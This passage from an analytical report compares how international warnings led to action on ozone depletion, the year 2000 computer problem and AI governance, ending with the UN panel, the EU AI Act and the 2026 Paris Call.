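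James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe give more weight to profit, arguing in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported a treaty because it stood to gain. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, and DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop and sell replacements. This helps explain why the company accepted limits in 1986, but it doesn't fit what DuPont did in 1988. In early March, its chairman wrote to US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Later that month, a panel of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The letter makes little sense if the company had been planning a profitable exit all along. The report appears to have changed the company's mind, perhaps by convincing it that a ban was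 now inevitable.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses the Montreal Protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. He cites EPA estimates, in 1985 dollars, that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. These amounts depend on guesses about the next century and a half, but the benefits would still be several times the costs if they were a tenth as large, so the United States had a strong reason to join out of self-interest.

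Sunstein's cost-benefit account explains American support better than Benedick's emphasis on diplomacy. But the EPA could only calculate the benefits because scientists had estimated how much ozone the world would lose, so Sunstein's account partly depends on Parson's. Neither account explains why European governments resisted for so long, since their citizens would also benefit from less skin cancer. The industry's interests and the pressure of a possible American trade ban matter more in their case. Parson's explanation fits the timing best, though nobody can test it properly with only one ozone treaty to study.

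### How standing panels kept the cuts up to date

The 1987 cuts were too small to stop chlorine levels in the stratosphere from rising, even if every country had complied. The treaty succeeded because governments had included a way to revise it.

The Montreal Protocol's members promised to review its controls at least every four years, using new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Three panels provide this information. One assesses the state of the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and the third the available technology and its cost. If the evidence supports faster cuts in a chemical that the treaty already covers, members can adjust the schedule. An adjustment binds all members without a new round of ratification, even if a minority votes against it, although in practice members have always agreed by consensus. Adding a chemical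 requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

NOAA has published a chronology that matches the early scientific assessments with the treaty's development. The main decisions for industrial countries were as follows.

| Meeting | What the evidence showed | What governments decided |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Growing CFC emissions would thin the ozone layer | Halve the use of five CFCs from 1998 |
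| London, 1990 | The 1987 cuts were inadequate | End CFCs and most uses of halons by 2000; create a fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Faster cuts were possible, and other chemicals also did harm | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; limit the first substitutes |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, was destroying ozone | End most uses by 2005; license trade in all these chemicals |
| Montreal, 2007 | The first substitutes were delaying recovery | Bring forward their phase-out |
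| Kigali, 2016 | The next substitutes, HFCs, were warming the climate | Cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 in most industrial countries |

*Developing countries have later deadlines. Dates are for the main uses and leave out exemptions.*

The technology panel was unusual because many of its members were engineers from companies that used the chemicals. They knew which replacements worked and could take new ideas back to their employers. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had used a CFC to clean circuit boards but stopped by early 1992, largely by changing its process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. Parson argues that such discoveries led to more, because the panel reported that deeper cuts were feasible, governments adopted them, and the new deadlines made more companies look for alternatives. Experts from industry could have exaggerated how badly their companies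 needed a chemical, but governments kept the final decision on exemptions. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has no comparable treaty whose limits governments could revise in response to its findings.

Poorer countries needed money as well as evidence. China and India declined to join the Montreal Protocol in 1987 because they did not want to pay for a problem caused mostly by rich countries. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and both countries then joined. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes how UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects under the supervision of an executive committee. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. After H1N1, experts proposed an emergency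 health fund, which ran out of money within four years of opening. The ozone fund has lasted longer, perhaps because poor countries' legal duties and rich countries' payments were part of the same bargain.

The panels have made mistakes. The treaty exempts feedstocks, which are ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products. In the 1990s, the technology panel estimated that well-run plants let only about 0.5 percent of them escape, and expected the total to fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the typical figure at 3.6 percent, partly by comparing reported production with measurements of the air. Feedstock use also rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024.

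Measurements also exposed cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though production was supposed to have stopped. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers. If the treaty had relied only on countries' own reports, the illegal production might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

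In September 2026 the WMO warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, governments discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on arrangements with the countries that would host them. In response to a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, they only encouraged countries to share data and asked for more analysis.

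### The recovery so far

Since peaking around 2000, ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. Researchers in the 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continued (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

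Leaks of feedstocks could delay recovery. Reimann and colleagues calculated when the ozone-destroying chemicals above the middle latitudes would fall back to their 1980 level. This would happen in 2073 at current leakage rates, in 2066 at the 0.5 percent rate that the panel assumed in the 1990s, and in 2065 with no leaks at all. Factories could therefore avoid nearly all the delay by meeting the 0.5 percent standard. These dates are later than 2040 because they refer to the chemicals. Ozone can recover sooner, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy it.

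The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working, because it also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, after unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air cold over a wider area. NOAA (2026) said the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. It quoted Paul Newman, a NASA-affiliated scientist, who estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

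In a 2009 study, Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty. In the simulation, CFC production grew by 3 percent a year, and by 2065 two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone. The scenario probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved, because the United States and others would surely have cut production as the damage grew. But scientists understand the chemistry well enough to rule out that the warnings were a false alarm, which no one can do for most prevented disasters.

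### Conditions that made agreement easier

A few companies in a few industrial countries made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could regulate factories rather than every refrigerator owner, and a handful of delegations could settle most of the treaty. The first cuts also covered only a few closely related chemicals. Many industries used CFCs, but no country's economy depended on them as it did on oil or coal.

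The availability of substitutes was probably the most important condition, though it is easy to overstate. In 1987, companies could already replace the CFCs in spray cans with cheap gases such as butane, but replacements for the CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners were not yet in commercial production. Governments knew that substitutes were technically possible and expected regulation to bring them to market. Regulation did so sooner than most people had predicted.

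Replacements were harder to find for methyl bromide, which farmers used to kill pests in the soil. American strawberry growers argued that nothing else worked as well at a reasonable price. The same treaty, panels and trade rules applied as for CFCs, but governments granted exemptions year after year. The United States kept using methyl bromide on strawberries until 2016, 11 years after the deadline, and countries may still use it without limit to fumigate goods in quarantine.

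## International warnings about the year 2000 computer problem

Computers that stored years as two digits were liable to go wrong on or around 1 January 2000, so governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing them. Unlike the deadline for methyl bromide, this one could not be extended. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

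### How two digits cause errors

Storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of the year. Suppose a pension office's program works out ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, it correctly calculates 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on how the programmer wrote the rest of the program, it might then reject the record, stop working or pay the wrong pension.

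Expiry dates cause similar trouble, since a card that expires in "00" seems to have expired in 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes card machines in Britain that looked four working days ahead, so they began refusing valid cards in December 1999.

The fault could also affect chips inside lifts, medical devices and industrial equipment. The OECD, in *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998), cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of such chips would fail, but the world had up to 25 billion of them. This bug was more worrying than others because many unrelated systems might fail at once, and there would be too few engineers to repair them all.

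### Warnings that followed national action

International bodies issued most of their warnings in 1998, when some large organisations were already well advanced in their repairs. The New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year repair project by the end of 1996. The British government helped set up a campaign group, Taskforce 2000, in 1996, and US President Bill Clinton created a national council in February 1998.

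OECD ministers asked for a report on the year 2000 problem in April 1998 and received it in September. The OECD warned that significant economic damage was likely in the short term, and listed ten areas for action, including small businesses, local government and testing across borders. But nearly all its members had already set up a national body to deal with the problem. The report could at most have sped up their work, but even the leading governments said they had at least half of it still to do.

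Financial supervisors had more direct influence over the firms they warned. *Global Round Table on the Year 2000* (BIS, 1998) reports that the BIS brought together more than 200 executives from 52 countries in April 1998. On the same day, four international committees covering banking, payments, insurance and securities agreed to form the Joint Year 2000 Council. In July the council recommended that every country adopt a national strategy. It also ran a website where foreign utilities could describe their preparations. Computerworld reported that the council's chairman said companies should assume a utility might have problems if it had posted nothing. That put some pressure on power and telephone companies, which bank supervisors could not regulate.

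The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the problem in June 1998. In a more specific resolution that December, *Global implications of the year 2000 date conversion problem of computers* (1999), it asked every member to appoint a national coordinator, involve private companies and plan for large failures before "the inflexible date of 31 December 1999". Coordinators from more than 120 countries met at UN headquarters four days later. They wanted a body to link their work, so in February 1999 a UN working group set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center with World Bank money ("Y2K" is short for "year 2000"). In its final report (2000), the center counted 45 regional conferences and said it had sent bulletins to correspondents in more than 170 countries about every ten days.

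The evidence that the UN influenced governments is strongest for developing countries. The World Bank surveyed 139 of them in late 1998 and found that 39.5 percent had a national coordinator and an action plan. *The Millennium Bug & Development* (Amenta and Alfred, 1999) reports that another 38 countries appointed coordinators after the UN meeting, which brought the total to 67 percent. These governments did what the General Assembly had just asked, and many had barely considered the problem before. The approaching deadline and the World Bank's grants to more than 90 countries probably contributed too.

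However, a coordinator counts only as a new process on the five-level scale. Howard's *World Bank, US State Dept. Warn Of Big Y2K Crisis* reported the World Bank's warning that only 15 percent of 139 developing countries had taken steps to fix the problem.

### Repairs, tests and spending

Most organisations began with an inventory, because they did not know what systems they had. Programmers could then rewrite dates with four digits, replace the system or use a cheaper method called windowing, which keeps two-digit years but treats 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The pension program would then correctly calculate 2000 − 1965 = 35, but it would read a birth year of 1915 as 2015.

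Testing was the largest task. American bank regulators expected it to take 50 to 60 percent of the time and cost (FFIEC, 1998). British government departments had more than 300,000 critical systems to check, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000). The Ministry of Defence identified over 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35 percent needed fixing. The government published traffic-light ratings to show the public how ready essential services were.

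Nobody knows what all this cost worldwide.

| Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $300–600 billion | Gartner Group, before 2000 | Software repairs, without chips or losses from disruption |
| $1.6 trillion | Software Productivity Research, 1997 | Also chips, databases and $300 billion for lawsuits and damages |
| $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000 | Private spending only |
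| $300–500 billion | Thomas, 2017 | Total cost, which he calls "not well evidenced" |

*The first two figures are forecasts, as the OECD reported them in 1998.*

Gartner also sold advice on the problem, so it had an interest in a large figure. Spending was hard to measure in any case, because many companies replaced old computers that they would have replaced a few years later anyway. National totals are doubtful too. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, suspects that Australia's official figure of A$12 billion is too high, since the federal government's own programme cost only A$544 million. International aid to developing countries was much smaller, at a little over $100 million in direct assistance and $169 million in World Bank loans.

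### What failed

The centre received reports from 159 countries and found no serious disruption of critical services on a national or regional scale. Most of the failures Thomas lists were small. Wind-shear warning systems at six American airports displayed an error until technicians restarted them, 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a video shop charged a customer $91,250 for a supposed 100-year film rental. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, but the cause was a faulty repair.

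The most harmful failure took much longer to notice. A laboratory system used in nine British hospitals began miscalculating women's ages in January 2000, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Some women who should have had further tests were told they did not need them. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

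### Prevented harm or false alarm

Quiggin, an Australian economist, thinks most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. He argues that, outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them. Thomas, a software engineer, considers the repairs a major success. Neither is neutral, since Quiggin had publicly criticised the effort in 1998 and 1999, and Thomas had led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte.

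The sceptics' best evidence is that countries that prepared late had few failures. Italy's coordinating body first met in February 1999, and Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid the country around the new year. The US State Department judged that about half of 161 countries faced a medium-to-high risk of failures in telecommunications, energy or transport. Little of the predicted disruption occurred, even in eastern Europe, where governments had done much less to prepare than the United States had. The centre was more accurate, predicting from September 1999 that there would be few serious disruptions, if any.

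Late starters benefited from work done elsewhere, which weakens the comparison as evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. Suppliers had already corrected software that many countries used, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing business programs from $1–2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents. Italy also spent an estimated $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The centre used telephone lines as a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems. Bulgaria spent only $2 per telephone line, which is harder for defenders of the effort to explain, although the country also depended less on computers.

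Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait as well, if late starters could borrow everyone else's repairs. That is a fair question about an ordinary office, but the whole world could not have waited, because someone had to make the repairs first. According to the centre, the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could least tolerate a failure.

Quiggin also predicted before the date that practically no critical systems would fail in 2000. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as computers began handling dates in 2000, and Quiggin knew of no failures in critical systems that year. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, likewise gave reasons not to panic after examining systems across Cambridge University. Correct predictions deserve more weight than hindsight, but many large organisations had already repaired their most important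 systems by 1999, so the lack of known failures that year was little evidence of how unrepaired systems would have performed.

Defenders can point to faults that engineers found in tests. When a Swedish nuclear operator set its computers' clocks to 1 January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. These tests prove that the fault was real and could stop important equipment, but not that leaving it unfixed would have caused a disaster. As Quiggin notes, engineers usually design critical equipment to go into its safest state when its controls fail.

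The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10 percent used dates, and 4 percent of those, or roughly three controllers, had faults. The other 829 tests were still useful because Kraft did not know in advance which controllers were faulty, and it would have had to stop a production process if one of the three failed.

The evidence on repairing systems after they fail supports both sides. In surveys taken before the date, over 70 percent of American companies said they had already experienced year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed. The bug was common, but companies could usually deal with it quickly. But waiting for failures works only if someone notices them, and in the British hospitals nobody did for months. Quiggin accepts that the most critical systems needed repair in advance, so the disagreement is about everything else, including the fax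 machines and microwave ovens that some offices checked.

Repairs to critical systems probably prevented real harm, while much of the other spending probably achieved little. Nobody can say how much, because the American and Australian governments did not seriously compare costs with benefits afterwards. Researchers could have counted failures throughout 2000 at similar firms in the same country, comparing those that had repaired their systems with those that had not. Small businesses would have suited such a study, but the United States had more than 23 million of them and no regular way to find out what had happened to them. There is also no model of the world's software, comparable to those of the ozone layer, for estimating what would have happened without the repairs.

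### Why owners paid for the repairs

Most of the money for repairs came from companies that no international body could command. The fixed date gave them a reason to act because, unlike the central bankers whom the BIS warned about debt, a manager with a faulty payroll system knew when the trouble would come. But the deadline alone was not enough, since Italy and many poorer countries were slow to start.

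Engineers also knew how to repair the fault, and could check the repair by turning a computer's clock forward. Governments cannot rehearse a pandemic as accurately. Computer owners who did nothing also risked bearing much of the loss themselves. Britain's tax authority spent £30 million on the problem, and the government estimated that a failure could have cost up to ten times as much.

Other institutions put organizations under pressure to act before the date arrived. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine banks whose machines rejected cards expiring in 2000, and the Johannesburg Stock Exchange threatened to remove companies that did not disclose their readiness (CIO's *International intrigue*). American regulators required nuclear plants to submit written plans and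 scheduled random inspections. Many insurers excluded year 2000 losses from their policies, which left owners to pay for any failure.

The same pressures encouraged waste. Managers risked blame and lawsuits if they ignored the problem, but if they overspent and nothing went wrong, they could credit the spending. According to Thomas, some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would buy replacements. Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries reacted so strongly. But Sweden, where lawsuits were much less of a threat, spent $318 per telephone line, the most of the 50 countries in the centre's comparison.

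## Warnings about AI and what has followed so far

Computer owners in 1999 knew what the year 2000 bug was, when it would cause trouble and how to test a repair. Governments that receive warnings about AI lack this knowledge. The dangers range from a stock market crash to the loss of human control over machines, nobody knows when they might occur, and specialists disagree about which safeguards would work. Many new bodies, summits and declarations have followed the warnings, along with one major law.

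### The dangers and the requests

The IMF's warning is the most specific about how harm would spread. In October 2026, Georgieva described how a few giant cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from them. The cloud companies are also borrowing heavily, and their share of the bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings rose from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. If AI earnings disappointed, share prices could fall and losses could spread from one company to the next, then to investors abroad. She also warned that AI helps attackers find and exploit software flaws faster, so one attack on a payment system could shake confidence in many banks.

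The IMF chief asked regulators to use their existing rules on banks' capital and concentrated lending, and to test whether banks could withstand cyberattacks. She did not set a deadline or single out any country. A week earlier she had told policymakers to stop delaying, according to Fortune's *IMF chief slams' cowardice to make 'tough political choices' on AI* (2026), but much of the action she wanted concerned government debt and inflation.

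The IMF chief's advice about AI itself was looser. At the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, she said the risks might exceed the opportunities without safeguards, but she considered industry self-regulation appropriate because governments were not well placed to oversee such a fast-changing sector. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, sat on the same panel and wanted firmer rules than she did, favouring regulation by the countries that produce AI. AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026) also quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who said advice is difficult because many people could lose their jobs if AI delivers the promised gains, and the investment boom could end in a financial crisis if it doesn't.

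The Financial Stability Board had discussed some of these risks in November 2024, in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. It worried that many banks depend on the same few suppliers of chips, cloud services and AI models, and that banks using similar models might trade in the same way. It asked financial authorities to monitor these risks and check whether their rules were adequate. In June 2024, the BIS had urged central banks to share data and experience of AI. When the Financial Stability Board looked again in October 2025, most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring.

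Two groups of scientists have issued broader warnings. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in 2023. About 100 experts contributed to each of its two editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. Both editions cover criminal misuse, malfunctions and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa.

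The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months (The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, 2026). Bengio added that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel also described a dilemma that the International AI Safety Report had raised in 2025: governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.

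UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most ambitious request. At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. Governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The recommendation has a deadline and is clearly addressed to governments, but a "framework" could be anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*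 (2026) notes, so his successor will have to press for it.

| Warning | Main danger | Who should do what | Response by early December 2026 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body, 2024 | Most countries have little say in how the world governs AI | UN members: create a scientific panel, a dialogue and a fund | Panel and dialogue at work | New body |
| Financial Stability Board, 2024 | Banks depend on the same few AI suppliers | Financial authorities: monitor the risks and review their rules | Monitoring under way, but at an early stage in 2025 | New process |
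| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Misuse, malfunctions and loss of control | Governments: no specific measure | Discussion at summits | Acknowledgement |
| UN scientific panel, July 2026 | Safeguards are falling behind | Governments: no specific measure | Discussion in Geneva | Acknowledgement |
| IMF, October 2026 | Debt-financed investment and cyberattacks | Financial regulators: use existing rules and test banks | Discussion among officials; a US complaint about the IMF's focus on risks | Acknowledgement |
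| Guterres, November 2026 | AI is advancing faster than governments can manage it | All governments: agree on a framework within a year | Less than two weeks old | None yet |

*The levels are judgements, not the institutions' own ratings.*

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

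### How the OECD's definition reached European law

The longest chain of events began in May 2019, when the OECD's members and six other countries adopted a Recommendation on AI. It set out principles, such as transparency and accountability, and defined the term "AI system". A month later the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, which brought in China and Russia. Both sets of principles are voluntary.

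The OECD's definition of AI had more effect than its principles. A law on AI has to specify what it covers, and the line between AI and ordinary software is hard to draw. A program that rejects every loan applicant who earns less than €20,000 is ordinary software. If the program instead works out from past loans which applicants are likely to default, most people would call it AI. In November 2023, the OECD revised its definition to draw the line at systems that infer how to produce their results.

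Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares four versions.

| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Defined by humans | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Part of the design |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Infers how to generate outputs, now including content | Varies between systems |
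| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Same as OECD, 2023 | Part of the design |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | "Perceive, learn and act" | Varies between systems |

The EU almost certainly took its definition from the OECD. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques. The final version dropped the list and followed new wording that the OECD had adopted a month before EU negotiators reached their deal. The Act's preamble says the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". The claim of influence therefore passes the timing and citation checks, and the earlier draft shows roughly what the EU might have done without the OECD.

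The decision to regulate came from the EU itself. A Commission expert group published ethics guidelines for AI a month before the OECD adopted its principles, and Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation in 2019 while seeking the Commission presidency. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament pressed for requirements for the large models behind such chatbots. The US Congress used the OECD's 2019 definition of AI almost word for word in a law on AI research, but passed nothing like the EU's AI Act.

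Salvaggio objects that the later definitions leave out the people who build AI and so obscure their responsibility. The objection has less force against the EU's AI Act, which assigns separate duties to the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. It applies more strongly to the UN panel's text, because the panel sets no such duties.

The Act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed that August, so the EU has reached the top level of the scale for part of the law. It then delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The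 National Law Review, sets out the new dates.

The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed to prove compliance were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms asked for a two-year pause. Both are plausible reasons for the postponement, and rules that nobody knows how to follow would protect few people. But the postponement leaves the high-risk rules at the fourth level, a commitment of law. These rules would affect more ordinary decisions about people's jobs, loans and schooling than any other part of the Act.

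### From the UN advisory report to the Geneva dialogue

In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI. It recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange on technical standards, a network for training officials, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

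Three days after the report came out, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology in which they agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. Drafts from the spring of 2024 already included both ideas, so the final report can't have been their source. But the advisory body had published an interim report in December 2023 and had consulted governments throughout. Its influence probably came through those earlier exchanges, much as IMF staff discuss their advice with a government before they publish it.

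The General Assembly set up the panel and dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the following month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026, but a large majority approved them.

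The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations came from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. One of the co-chairs, the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", according to IT-Online, a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter. The organisers had a smaller aim, and GDN Online reported that the meeting was "not intended to forge a treaty".

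Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise, provided countries weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits.
- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage.
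- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points include no measures or dates, and they record the co-chairs' observations rather than promises by governments. There was even less agreement on human rights than the summary suggests. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights explicitly. The scholars also found very little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. They thought access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could lead to commitments.

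The dialogue, a meeting of 163 delegations about access, is a reasonable response to the advisory body's warning that most of the world was being left out, but it does little about the scientific panel's warning that safeguards are falling behind. Many governments seem to fear missing out on AI more than they fear the technology itself, which is understandable in a country with few computers and no AI developers. Even funding for access has been slow to arrive, since the Bridgetown summit in November was still appealing to governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' AI capacity.

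### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

National governments have run a separate series of meetings since 2023. The Paris Call came from talks that French President Emmanuel Macron convened outside the main series, but it builds on the earlier promises.

| Meeting | Main result | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Both signed |
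| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks; ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes | US joined the network; China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed; US refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration | Both endorsed it |
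| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies promised common methods for testing AI and managing its risks | Neither signed |

The early summits led to some practical work. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced AI around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and other countries followed. The network agreed in Seoul still exists, although its members have since removed the word "safety" from its name.

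Seoul also provides the best evidence that a summit changed what companies did. The 16 companies promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, an account of which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such documents in 2023, and Google did so a few days before the Seoul meeting, so the summit does not explain theirs. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first ones in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is hard to explain without the promise. The result is still modest, because the companies chose their own limits and can change them.

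At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they hoped to propose shared thresholds, beyond which the risk from an AI model would be unacceptable, in time for the Paris summit, but that summit produced no such proposals.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 returns to the same problem. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models and managing their risks, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format. They also promised to comply with safety standards recognised by national authorities. The list published with the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) was as follows:

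- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs
- **Civil society and research groups:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri

The United States, China, Britain, Germany and India are not on the list. Google and Meta, which had both made the Seoul commitments, are also missing. Five of the ten companies on the list had also signed in Seoul. The declaration is still open for others to join.

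Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. It promises independent outside evaluation of AI models but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word. The difference matters because verification means checking that others keep their promises, but it may be only an editing slip.

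The next day, far more governments, dozens in all, signed a separate, narrower declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

The Paris Call is a new process on the five-level scale. Its signatories have promised to build a framework but have not passed a law or committed money to it.

### Companies, incidents and national politics

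The international bodies deserve credit for the institutions they asked for, since the UN's scientific panel and dialogue probably would not exist without the UN. It is much harder to show that warnings led governments to restrict AI.

The Paris Call lists the work it builds on, including the Seoul commitments, the G7's earlier Hiroshima process on AI, a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an appeal by the leaders of Finland and Norway. It does not list the UN panel's report. The panel may still have influenced it, since Bengio signed the declaration for LawZero, the research organisation he founded. Participants also tend to credit their own side. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the Bridgetown summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

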